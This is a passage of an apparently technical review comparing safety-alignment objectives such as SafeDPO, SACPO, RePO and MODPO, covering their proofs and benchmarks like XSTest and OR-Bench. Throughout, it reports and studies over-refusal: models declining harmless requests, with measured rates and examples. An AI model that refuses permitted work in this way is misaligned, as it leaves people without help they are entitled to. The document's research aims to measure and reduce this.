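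The ablation results are consistent with this. With α = 0 and without equal batches, BFPO's harmless share was 88.76%, slightly below IPO's, and its helpfulness was 15.59. Equal batches raised the harmless share to 92.87%, and α = 0.5 raised it to 95.24%. Zhang and colleagues describe the IPO baseline as trained on a naive mix, so it may not have had equal batches, and adding them could bring IPO even closer to BFPO.

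They also tried using BFPO to make Zephyr-7b-beta safer, a chat model that others had trained with DPO for helpfulness. They collected 1,500 harmful prompts that drew harmful responses from the model, and had a classifier and a ranking model label two responses to each. BFPO raised the share of harmless responses from 62.94% to 88.79%, compared with 74.39% for DPO and 72.82% for IPO. Helpfulness also rose, from 10.99 to 14.41. The paper lists 13.07 for all three baselines, which may be an error.

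### One model that takes the weights as input

MODPO trains a separate model for each weighting, and the number of models needed grows quickly with more goals. Several later methods instead train one model that receives the weights along with the prompt.

*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) draws a random set of weights at each training step, feeds it to the network, and minimizes the weighted sum of the DPO losses for the separate goals. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, so they add up to 1. For language models, the weights control a mask on a short learned prefix. After training, blending the trained model's scores with the base model's gives the solution for a larger strength β.

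This method applies DPO loss weighting in a single network, so it weights the losses, whereas MODPO weights the rewards. Using one model for all weightings reduces the amount of training, but pooling the labels still causes blurring.

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, weight the rewards. Their method, MO-ODPO, writes the weights into the prompt as text, such as a line giving one number for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A training step then has four parts:

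1. Draw random weights, rounded to one decimal place, and add them to the prompt.
2. Sample two responses from the current model.
3. Score both responses with a reward model for each goal, and add up the weighted scores.
4. Mark the response with the higher total as chosen and make an ordinary DPO update.

The reward models don't take the weights as input, so a response gets the same scores under every weighting. As in C-DPO, the labels record which response scored higher but not by how much, so two nearby weightings can produce identical labels for a pair.

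Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on HH-RLHF with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, at 11 weightings. With the larger model, MO-ODPO's frontier was better than those of prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning, averaging the parameters of single-goal reinforcement-learning models, and writing target reward values into the prompt. Averaging two single-goal models trained with online DPO reached higher scores at the extremes but gave worse trade-offs in between. They didn't compare MO-ODPO with MODPO, so these results can't show how much quality is lost by using one shared model instead of training a separate model for each weighting.

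Lee, Cho and Park (2026) made that comparison for reinforcement learning in *Which Preferences to Train On?* Their model, MAESTRO, also reads the weights from the prompt, but it is trained with PPO instead of DPO, and an adversary keeps shifting the random weights towards those on which the current model performs worst. They found that no fixed distribution of weights worked for every pair of goals. Concentrating on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but poorly for humor and helpfulness.

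On BeaverTails, with Llama 2 7B, MAESTRO matched or beat 11 MORLHF models, one for each tested weighting. It took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for the 11 models and 18.53 for averaging two single-goal models. It stayed ahead when Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with reward models not used in training. The baselines did not include MODPO or MO-ODPO.

In one sample from the paper, a user asks a harmless question about which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. At equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds advice about local laws and licenses. With all the weight on harmlessness, it says only that it can't answer. This over-refusal happens because a single weight applies to every prompt, dangerous or not.

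At the other end of the scale, the training objective gives no weight to avoiding harm. A developer who deploys a prompt-conditioned model would therefore need to stop users from writing their own weightings into the prompt. That precaution isn't needed when each weighting has its own model and the developer releases only some of them.

*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) instead infers the weights from each prompt. In principle, this could give a dangerous question a high weight on safety and the hunting question a high weight on helpfulness, which no fixed w can do. The paper reports gains over earlier multi-objective methods on tasks including summarization, question answering and mathematical reasoning. For safety, the method would be limited by how well it distinguishes dangerous prompts from harmless ones that look similar, an ability a model also needs to avoid over-refusal.

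## What do the proofs guarantee, and what do they leave out?

The proofs for C-DPO, SACPO, SafeDPO and MODPO each describe an ideal model. A trained network can fall short of it, and some of these ideal models allow undesirable behavior.

### What the theorems assume

| Assumption | Meaning | Problem in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimization | Training reaches the lowest possible loss, and the network can represent any distribution over responses | Training stops early, and networks are limited |
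| Enough data | The comparisons cover every response that matters | Most possible responses never appear, and few prompts are harmless |
| Correct preference model | Annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts | Datasets often hold one noisy label per pair |
| A safe response exists | The reference model has some chance of responding safely to every prompt | Almost none, since it can refuse |

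Kim and colleagues call the last assumption mild because a safe refusal is always available. Their proof supports this. Suppose the reference model responds safely with probability at least δ, and a penalty $C$ applies to unsafe responses. The ideal model's chance of an unsafe response is then at most ε if

$$C \ge (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log \frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

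In the household-chemicals example, rewards run from 0 to 3 and half the reference model's replies are safe. With β = 1, a penalty of 7.6 is enough to bring unsafe replies below 1%. If one reply in a million were safe, the required penalty would rise only to 21.4.

The other assumptions are harder to satisfy. Wachi and colleagues bounded how far SACPO can miss its target when its estimates are wrong, assuming that reward and safety are linear functions of shared features of the text. Their bounds grow with $e^{2\Gamma/\beta}$, where Γ is the total error in the reward, the safety score and λ. At β = 0.1, the value in SACPO's helpfulness stage, a total error of 0.5 makes this factor about 22,000. The bound is then far larger than any violation that could occur, so it guarantees nothing. Keeping the factor below 10 requires a total error under 0.12.

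Γ is also largest for responses unlike those in the data, and the bounds average it over the ideal model's responses. The data therefore have to cover the answers a good model would give, which is hard to achieve with datasets built from red-team prompts.

### Safe answers that pay for unsafe ones

Even a perfectly trained model can give unsafe answers if the constraint applies only to the average cost. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5, where a positive cost means the answer is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one of the two answers is unsafe.

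They also tested this in training, starting with a model whose average cost was already below zero but which gave unsafe responses nearly half the time. Further training under the average-cost constraint left it prone to unsafe responses, because it already satisfied the constraint.

Their remedy, RePO, replaces the cost c with max(c, 0). A very safe response then counts the same as a barely safe one, so safe responses can't offset harmful ones. RePO uses reinforcement learning, and trains on the helpfulness reward alone when a response is safe and on a mix of that reward and the cost when it is unsafe. The penalty λ rises, up to a cap, as long as any unsafe responses remain, and it never falls.

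In the chemicals example, the change also affects refusals. These are the ideal models at β = 1:

| λ | Ordinary cost: harmful | Helpful and safe | Refusal | Rectified cost: harmful | Helpful and safe | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 64% | 24% | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 50% | 50% | 8% | 81% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 27% | 73% | 2% | 86% | 12% |
| unlimited | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 88% | 12% |

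With the rectified cost, refusals level off at 12% instead of rising with λ, and the limit is SafeDPO's ideal model.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO on two starting models. They used a cost model and GPT-4 separately to classify responses as safe or unsafe, with partly different prompts for each.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
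|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | +4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Safe RLHF on Llama shows the compensation clearly, since its average cost is well below zero even though almost a quarter of its responses are unsafe. SACPO on Llama didn't meet the average constraint. Evaluating with the cost model favors RePO somewhat, because RePO trained against it, but GPT-4 also ranked RePO safest on both starting models. The main comparisons don't measure refusals of harmless requests, so they can't confirm the leveling-off in the table above.

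### Why many methods still use averages

The usual defense of average constraints is that they are easier to solve. Peng and colleagues themselves describe finding a model that is safe on every response as notoriously hard, if it is possible at all. With an average constraint, strong duality holds, so some finite λ gives exactly the best constrained model. The proof requires a model that satisfies the constraint with some margin, and Wachi and colleagues point out that a model that refuses any doubtful request meets this condition.

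That cautious model also puts an upper bound on λ. In the chemicals example, always refusing gives an average cost of −2, which makes the bound about 1.6, while the true value of λ is 0.48. The rectified cost can't average below zero, so no such model exists for it. Strong duality is therefore likely to fail, which is why RePO treats λ as a growing penalty instead of searching for one right value.

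A second defense of average constraints is that they make models less cautious. SafeDPO refused more of the harmless XSTest prompts than any other method compared. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its hard constraint. They argue that methods that limit the average can still give doubtful responses a small probability, while SafeDPO avoids any response that resembles an unsafe one.

The ideal models don't show this. In the chemicals example, the average constraint with a limit of zero gives 11% refusals. The hard constraint removes all the harmful answers and raises refusals only to 12%. The extra caution must come from something in real training.

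Labeling errors are one possible cause of the extra refusals. Suppose labelers wrongly mark the helpful safe answer unsafe one time in ten, roughly the rate that the BeaverTails agreement figures suggest, but always mark the refusal safe. In one comparison in ten, SafeDPO then treats the refusal as the winner and applies the full safety margin against the helpful answer. With β = 1 and Δ = 10, the loss is lowest when the model refuses about 23% of the time instead of 12%. Real networks probably also spread such errors to similar prompts. I know of no experiment separating this effect from that of the hard constraint, so Kim and colleagues' explanation remains plausible.

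### When the model is a neural network

Strong duality depends on being able to mix models, meaning that if two models are available, so is one that flips a coin to decide which of them answers. This holds for the set of all probability distributions, where Huang and colleagues prove that there is no duality gap. It may not hold for a network with a fixed architecture, because there may be no parameter setting that reproduces the mixture.

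Suppose training can produce only these three models, and the limit on average cost is zero:

| Model | Reward minus KL penalty | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.0 | +1 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.0 | −1 |

The middle model is the best one that meets the limit. But with a penalty weight λ on cost, the bold model scores 2 − λ, the cautious one scores λ, and the middle one scores 0.8. At least one of the other two scores 1 or more at every λ, so no λ selects the middle model. The tightest upper bound this method can prove is 1.0, the true best value is 0.8, and the difference of 0.2 is the duality gap. A search for λ would jump between the bold and cautious models, the kind of instability that *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* sets out to prevent.

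Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) address this gap in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*. They argue that methods that update the model and λ together often fail to converge, and that methods that compute λ in advance are not optimal for a real network. Their method alternates between training the network for the current λ and adjusting λ. They prove that it comes close to the best constrained network, with an error that depends on how well the network can represent arbitrary distributions. This is reassuring for large networks, but the size of the error is hard to know for any particular one. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* leaves extending its own guarantees to networks for future work, because the problem may no longer be convex.

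SafeDPO avoids the duality gap because it has no λ to search for, but a network can still only approach the ideal of never giving an unsafe response, because the function that computes a language model's probabilities never returns exactly zero. Nguyen and colleagues state the corresponding condition for BSO, whose main theorem holds "under sufficient model capacity".

Another response is to test the trained model instead of relying on a proof about an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a safety test after training, and the test allows for error in the estimated cost. The paper reports that the method, applied to three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, produced safe models with high probability.

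C-DPO's λ = 0.4 model had an average cost of −0.58 over 10,000 responses, with a spread of 16.70. If the spread is a standard deviation and the responses are independent, the 95% upper bound on the true average is about −0.31, and the model passes such a test. But the responses came from only 2,000 prompts. If the five responses to each prompt had nearly the same cost, the bound would be about +0.03, and the model would fail. Even a pass would certify only the average cost, as scored by the cost model, on prompts like those in the test.

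### Must the data come from the reference model?

Cherednichenko and Klypa, who developed Suan, make a different objection. They write that some guarantees for DPO-style methods assume the reference model wrote the responses in the training data, which is rarely true. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first to bring it closer to the data, but Cherednichenko and Klypa find this unconvincing.

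Their claim is about "some" guarantees, and they cite an earlier analysis of DPO, not the proofs for SACPO or SafeDPO, which don't appear to need the assumption. With unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the DPO loss for a pair is lowest when the model's gap between the two responses matches the reward gap. This holds whether the pair makes up 1% or 50% of the data, and regardless of who wrote the responses. Kim and colleagues' proof that swapping and dropping pairs is valid also works pair by pair. SACPO's error bounds depend on what the data cover, but not on who wrote them.

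The source of the data matters when the ideal conditions don't hold. A rare pair gives a noisy estimate, and a network that can't fit every pair will favor the common ones. MoCAN needs responses from the reference model to calculate λ, but it samples them itself.

The evidence also suggests that training on data from the model itself would not fix this. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, pairs of each model's own responses weakened its refusals, while responses from a range of other models did not.

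Cherednichenko and Klypa's better argument is that training rarely converges, so the path of the updates matters more than the ideal endpoint. When they varied β on Llama-3.1, it did not predictably limit drift in either DPO or SafeDPO, and at β = 0.01 the quality of DPO's output collapsed. If β doesn't work as the derivation requires, we can't assume that the trained model has the ideal model's other properties either.

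### No constraint counts refusals

Even if all these assumptions held, a model could still over-refuse, because every constraint in these methods is an upper limit on harm. Refusals score low on harm, so a model that refuses everything satisfies both the average constraint and the hard constraint. The proofs rely on refusals being safe to guarantee that a safe option exists.

The only thing that can make the ideal model answer a harmless question is the rest of the objective. For a prompt with one good answer $a$ and one refusal $f$, the ideal model under an average constraint satisfies

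$$\frac{\pi^*(f)}{\pi^*(a)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\; e^{-\left[(r_a - r_f) - \lambda (c_a - c_f)\right]/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model refuses 5% of the time, the answer is worth two points more than the refusal, and the cost model scores the refusal one point safer. With β = 1, the ideal model refuses 0.7% of the time at λ = 0, 5% at λ = 2 and 12.5% at λ = 3. λ is the same for every prompt, and the dangerous prompts largely determine it, so a dataset full of them can make the model refuse harmless questions more often than it did before training.

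Under the hard constraint, the λ term disappears because both responses are safe, and refusals stay at 0.7%. On XSTest, SafeDPO refused harmless questions most often, although by this reasoning it should refuse them least. The theorem does not cover the cause of this discrepancy.

Two terms in the formula discourage over-refusal. The KL penalty keeps the refusal rate near the reference model's but can't push it lower, and the DPO loss applies the penalty only through the responses in the data. Only the reward term actively favors answering, and the comparisons behind it come almost entirely from prompts written to provoke harm. The loss doesn't directly reward answering an ordinary question that happens to contain an alarming word. The model's behavior on such questions depends on how it generalizes from dangerous prompts, where refusing was often the preferred response.

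One could add the missing constraint on refusals. Let q be 1 if a response refuses a harmless prompt and 0 otherwise, and require the average of q to stay below, for example, 2%. The score becomes $r - \lambda c - \mu q$, where μ is a second multiplier, and the closed-form solution works as before. Wachi and colleagues extend SACPO to several constraints and suggest limiting bias or requiring a minimum diversity of output, but they don't mention limiting refusals. Training would need labels for which prompts are harmless, and the PKU datasets lack them.

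The extra constraint would also make the mildest assumption in the proofs harder to satisfy. A model that refuses everything would no longer meet all the limits, so a proof would have to assume that some model can tell harmless prompts from dangerous ones.

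## How are over-refusal and harmful compliance measured?

The proofs do not cover refusals of harmless requests, so researchers have to measure these by experiment. They need harmless prompts to measure over-refusal and harmful prompts to measure harmful compliance. A person or a program then classifies each response as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer. The classification rules can change a score by 20 points or more.

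### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

Ordinary requests rarely trigger refusals, so test sets for over-refusal use harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *XSTest* has 250 of them, 25 in each of ten types. Some use violent words in a harmless sense or ask for a definition, such as "What is LSD?". Others place a crime in a video game or ask for a fictional character's private details, such as James Bond's social security number. *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". These catch models that answer everything, but they aren't meant as a full safety test.

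The prompts are short English questions, and a good score shows only that a model avoids these particular mistakes. By 2024 the test had become easy for strong models. Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all the safe prompts properly, according to Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, who automated the search for harder ones:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safeguards, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories.
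2. The same model rewrote each one into five prompts that should be harmless but still likely to trigger a refusal.
3. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe, and the researchers kept those that won a majority.

OR-Bench contains 80,000 prompts, including a request for legitimate ways to keep one's assets from being discovered. Its hard subset consists of about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. A separate set of 600 harmful prompts tests whether a model answers indiscriminately.

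Refusal rates are far higher on OR-Bench's hard subset than on the full set. Llama-3-8B refused 69.3% of the hard prompts, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas measured 11.1% for the same model on OR-Bench, probably on the full set. An OR-Bench score therefore means little unless the paper names the subset.

The hard subset may also contain prompts that deserve a refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that pass would be harmful, though they put the real starting share lower. That would be about 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. Since models refuse harmful prompts more often, selecting for refusals would concentrate the harmful prompts in the hard subset.

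### Harmful prompts

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are collections of harmful requests. Cherednichenko and Klypa tested their models on 450 HarmBench prompts, which cover copyright violations, harmful requests with a supporting text, and ordinary harmful requests. They also used a base set of 540 prompts from SORRY-Bench, which has about 9,200. They report the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe response, but they don't say who or what judged the responses.

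Papers that use the same prompts can measure different things. In their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues scored SORRY-Bench by the share of responses that were refusals. If someone asks how to hurt an ex-partner and the model suggests ways to cope with the anger, the response may be a non-refusal by this measure but safe by one that scores harmfulness. Al Hasan and Biswas avoid this confusion by labeling responses as refusals, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, and counting only unsafe compliance as harmful.

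This may partly explain two findings that seem to conflict. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two error rates across 21 models, while Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between refusing safe prompts and refusing toxic ones. Cui and colleagues counted refusals for both kinds of prompt, so a model that refuses readily scores high on both. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so the definitions can't be the whole explanation.

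### Newer tests and private ones

Much of this material is now too easy for strong models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, 5,914 of them benign, and gave them to six models. The classic over-refusal sets were close to saturated, presumably meaning that the models refused very few of their prompts. These sets remain useful for testing the small open models in this literature, which still refuse many harmless questions after safety training.

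Some newer tests look for prompts that particular models refuse. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) generated prompts separately for each model and combined them into OverBench, a set of 450,000. The paper doesn't analyze justified refusals, so a developer would also need a set of harmful prompts.

TwinPrompt (2025) and SGXSTest (2024) pair harmful prompts with benign ones, which makes the two error rates easier to compare. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) used both, but kept at most 30 prompts per condition, all ones on which a model behaved differently with and without safety training. This sample suits a study of where refusal happens inside a network, but it is too small for comparing training methods because one response changes the rate by more than three percentage points.

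Developers' own reports are hard to compare with any of these results. Cui and colleagues note that Meta replaced XSTest with private data when it evaluated Llama 3. Outsiders can't rerun a test on private prompts, but they can compare trends. The results from Cui and colleagues agreed with Meta's claim that over-refusal had fallen since Llama 2. Anthropic also claimed a reduction for Claude 3, but Cui and colleagues found a higher rate than for most other models.

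### What counts as a refusal, and who decides

A model can refuse and answer in the same response, which XSTest calls a partial refusal. When asked about good ways of killing time at an airport, for example, Llama 2 first declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested some ways to pass the time. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate is 38% or 59.6%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

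Kim and colleagues include partial refusals in SafeDPO's XSTest score, consistent with the definition of over-refusal used here. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses similar labels on OR-Bench and XSTest, and counts both direct and indirect refusals.

XSTest reports hand labels for every response and compares two automated methods. One searches for openings such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and the other asks GPT-4 to classify the response. The table gives the share of responses that each method counted as full or partial refusals.

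| Model and prompts | Hand labels | Phrase search | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with system prompt, safe prompts | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B with safety prompt, safe prompts | 18.8% | 15.2% | 9.6% |
| Mistral 7B without safety prompt, unsafe prompts | 36.0% | 7.5% | 27.5% |

GPT-4 missed most of the partial refusals. Phrase search missed most of Mistral's refusals of unsafe prompts and wrongly counted a sympathetic reply that began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" as a refusal. On the safe prompts, all three methods ranked the five tested models in the same order, so a cheap judge can still be good enough for ranking. But rates from different judges aren't comparable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) still used phrase search to score over-refusal on five benchmarks.

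Measured harmful compliance depends even more on the judge. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two models from different families label the same responses, the judges' results were very similar for over-refusal but varied substantially for harmful compliance. Some judges also refuse to classify the most harmful responses. GPT-4 refused to classify 11 of Mistral's responses, which included instructions for murder. XSTest counted these as compliance, but excluding them would have made Mistral look safer.

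*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* uses a stricter method, counting a response as a refusal only when two judges from different model families agree. It records requests blocked by the provider's filter separately, since the model never got to answer them.

### Thresholds, averages and temperature

A cost model scores each response, and the researcher chooses the score above which a response counts as harmful. Kim and colleagues count a response as safe if its cost is at most zero, or if GPT-4 gives it more than 5 out of 10 for harmlessness. Many responses may lie near the threshold. By the earlier bell-curve estimate, about 22% of the responses from C-DPO's λ = 1 model are unsafe at a threshold of zero. This falls to 18% if the threshold is two points higher and rises to 27% if it is two points lower.

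The average cost and the share of safe responses can also rank two methods differently. With the older cost model in the SafeDPO paper, Safe RLHF had a higher average harmlessness score (the cost with its sign reversed) than SafeDPO, 11.8 compared with 7.7, but a smaller share of safe responses, 91.25% compared with 96%. Safe RLHF's safest responses raised its average, as in the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues described, so the share of unsafe responses is the better measure of harmful compliance.

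Sampling temperature affects both error rates. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, so the test doesn't show its less likely responses. In the household-chemicals example, a tester who looked only at the most likely reply would judge C-DPO's ideal model at λ = 1 to be perfect, although 12% of its replies are harmful.

Cui and colleagues found that temperature had little effect on two models that refused most of the hard prompts. Claude 3 Haiku refused 96.2% at temperature 0 and 95.5% at temperature 1, while Llama-2-7B refused 87.4% and 85.5%. Models that refuse a prompt only some of the time are probably more sensitive to temperature. XSTest and OR-Bench use temperature 0 for their main results, whereas Cherednichenko and Klypa sampled their safety responses at temperature 1. A developer who plans to sample at temperature 1 should test at that temperature,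 with several responses per prompt.

### Broken text looks safe

A model that has lost the ability to write sensible text could in principle get a perfect score on tests of both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Its output rarely contains usable instructions for a crime, so a harm judge may pass it as safe. If the over-refusal test searches for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and finds none, it counts the output as an answer.

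Cherednichenko and Klypa warn that plain DPO's attack success rate at β = 0.01 does not show how safe the model is, because its output had collapsed. They also shade the results in their safety table where quality had degraded too far.

A SafeDPO version of Gemma-2 shows why a separate ability check matters. Only 1.4% of AdvBench's harmful prompts succeeded against it, but its accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, was 33.2%, down from 64.3% before preference training. Guessing would give 25%. The model may have learned to avoid harm, but it had also lost much of its general ability, and the attack success rate can't distinguish between these two changes.

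### A judge from the same family as the training data

SafeDPO and several competing methods were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, and their outputs were then scored with a cost model from the same Peking University group. If annotators wrongly labeled some kind of answer as safe, a model trained on those labels can reproduce the mistake, and the cost model can score it as safe.

The clearest case is Safe RLHF, whose lead under the group's older scoring models disappeared under other judges. Kim and colleagues call the group's newer "unified" scoring models independent, but the same group released them, and the paper doesn't describe their training data. The newer models are less closely tied to Safe RLHF than the older ones, but they may still reflect the dataset's definition of harm.

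Human judgments give some reassurance. Kim and colleagues had the starting model, Safe RLHF and SafeDPO each answer the last 100 test prompts twice. Five annotators who passed a screening test labeled every response for safety and helpfulness.

| Model | Safe: humans | Safe: cost model | Safe: GPT-4 | Helpful: humans | Helpfulness: GPT-4 (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.0% | 45.5% | 53.0% | 86.8% | 4.25 |
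| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 89.0% | 96.6% | 49.7% | 7.68 |
| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 96.9% | 100% | 49.9% | 8.14 |

The cost model's safety rates were close to the human ones, although it scored all 798 test prompts. So it seems reasonably reliable on prompts like those in the dataset, but there is less reason to trust it on others, such as the harmless but alarming prompts in XSTest.

### Judges that reward safety as helpfulness

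Human raters found the starting model by far the most helpful, while GPT-4 ranked it last on helpfulness. The starting model often answered dangerous questions directly.

The annotators had instructions to ignore morality and personal safety when judging helpfulness. In one example, a frustrated user asks how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. A response with tactics for avoiding detection counted as helpful but harmful, while one that suggested breaks and breathing exercises counted as safe but not helpful.

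GPT-4's instructions called for accurate, complete and polite answers but didn't tell it to ignore safety. Across the eight models that Kim and colleagues scored, GPT-4's helpfulness score and its harmless ratio have a correlation of about 0.99, so GPT-4 was in effect measuring safety twice. The results also varied with the wording of the instructions. With three different templates, DPO-HELPFUL beat the starting model on helpfulness in 38%, 59% and 47% of comparisons.

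Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement between people and automated judges to different definitions. They say responses that redirect a harmful request often have both safe and helpful labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. This is odd because annotators were supposed to rank helpfulness without regard to law or morality under the BeaverTails guide. They may not always have followed the guide, or the redirecting answers may simply have been better written.

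Neither definition gives a good measure of helpfulness on dangerous prompts. A perfectly safe model loses points for every dangerous request it refuses under the human definition and gains them under GPT-4's apparent definition. Comparing helpfulness only where both responses are safe, as Kim and colleagues also did, removes most of this problem, but it means SafeDPO is compared with each competitor on a different set of prompts. By the cost model's labels, SafeDPO and Safe RLHF were both safe on 701 of the 798 prompts, but SafeDPO and DPO-HELPFUL were both safe on only 300. It's simpler to measure helpfulness on harmless prompts, where helpfulness and safety don't conflict.

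### How a single operating point misleads

Suppose a paper compares a new method with plain DPO trained on the harmlessness ordering. Each method has one setting that controls the strength of its safety training. The numbers below are invented.

| Setting | Plain DPO: harmful compliance | Plain DPO: over-refusal | New method: harmful compliance | New method: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15% | 2% | 10% | 5% |
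| Middle | 8% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| Strong | 2% | 9% | 2% | 12% |

The paper compares plain DPO at its middle setting with the new method at its strong one. Harmful compliance falls from 8% to 2%, while over-refusal rises from 4% to 12%. But plain DPO at its strong setting also reaches 2% harmful compliance, with 9% over-refusal, so it matches the new method's safety with fewer unnecessary refusals.

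Plain DPO also over-refuses less at 5% harmful compliance, although no plain DPO model in the table has that rate. Picking at random between the middle and strong models for each request would give 5% harmful compliance and 6.5% over-refusal, compared with 8% over-refusal for the new method. Plain DPO therefore has the better frontier throughout the range that both methods cover.

Adding the two error rates together doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking can depend on how they are weighted, and people may reasonably disagree about the weights. In the paper's comparison, plain DPO has a lower total than the new method, 12 points to 14. If harmful compliance counts double, the new method has the lower total, 16 points to 20. Comparing over-refusal rates at equal harmful compliance requires no weights.

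### A fair comparison

These problems suggest a protocol for comparing safety objectives:

1. Sweep the main setting of every method, including plain DPO, and name the ordering that plain DPO was trained on. The setting might be β, SafeDPO's margin Δ, C-DPO's limit or MODPO's weight. Each method should get a similar amount of tuning, on prompts that the final test doesn't use.
2. Measure both errors for every model, with the same prompts, temperature and judges. The harmless prompts should include alarming-sounding ones, and at least one judge should come from outside the family of the training data. People should check a sample of its labels.
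3. Plot harmful compliance against over-refusal and compare the methods at the same harmful compliance. If their ranges don't overlap, the experiment can't show which has the better frontier.
4. Report sampling error for the prompts and repeat the training with several random seeds.
5. Check general ability with ordinary instructions and with tests of knowledge or reasoning. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, for this purpose alongside its harmful and benign prompts.

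Sampling error is larger than many papers' tables suggest. In the invented example, the two methods have over-refusal rates of 9% and 12% at 2% harmful compliance. On XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points if the two sets of errors are independent, so the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, and the gap is a little over twice the standard error. Giving both models the same prompts and counting only those on which they differ usually makes the comparison more precise.

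Small harmful compliance rates are just as uncertain. On XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, a rate of 2% is only four responses. SafeDPO gave no unsafe responses to these prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5% on similar ones. It refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, an over-refusal rate of 12.4% with a 95% range of roughly 8% to 17%. No other method refused more than 4%, and the choice of prompts alone can't explain that gap. It could explain most of the differences among the other methods, where those trained on safety refused 1.2% to 4%.

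## Do these objectives beat plain DPO in direct comparisons?

These objectives do not convincingly beat plain DPO in direct comparisons. Only two published studies seem to compare any of them with plain DPO on both over-refusal and harmful compliance, and the two disagree about SafeDPO. In the SafeDPO paper, SafeDPO gave no harmful answers but refused three times as many harmless prompts as DPO trained on the harmlessness ordering. In the Suan paper, it refused fewer harmless prompts than plain DPO but became much worse at difficult ordinary tasks. SACPO did slightly better than plain DPO on both errors, but chance could explain the difference. C-DPO, MODPO and BFPO appear to have no published over-refusal test.

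### Seven methods on XSTest

Kim and colleagues tested seven models on the 250 harmless and 200 unsafe prompts of XSTest, using GPT-5.1 to judge the responses. They counted partial refusals as refusals and calculated the harmless ratio on only the unsafe prompts. The counts below are the published percentages multiplied by the number of prompts.

| Method | Over-refusal | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless ratio | Harmful answers |
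|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-HELPFUL (helpfulness ordering) | 0% | 0 of 250 | 14.5% | 171 of 200 |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER (helpfulness ordering, chosen response always safe) | 0.4% | 1 | 26.5% | 147 |
| DPO-HARMLESS (harmlessness ordering) | 4% | 10 | 81.5% | 37 |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 8 | 84.5% | 31 |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 6 | 86% | 28 |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 3 | 84.5% | 31 |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 31 | 100% | 0 |

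Almost any safety training would beat DPO-HELPFUL and DPO-SAFEBETTER on harmful compliance, so the important baseline is DPO-HARMLESS. At face value, Safe RLHF, SACPO and P-SACPO all beat it on both errors, while SafeDPO does better on one and worse on the other.

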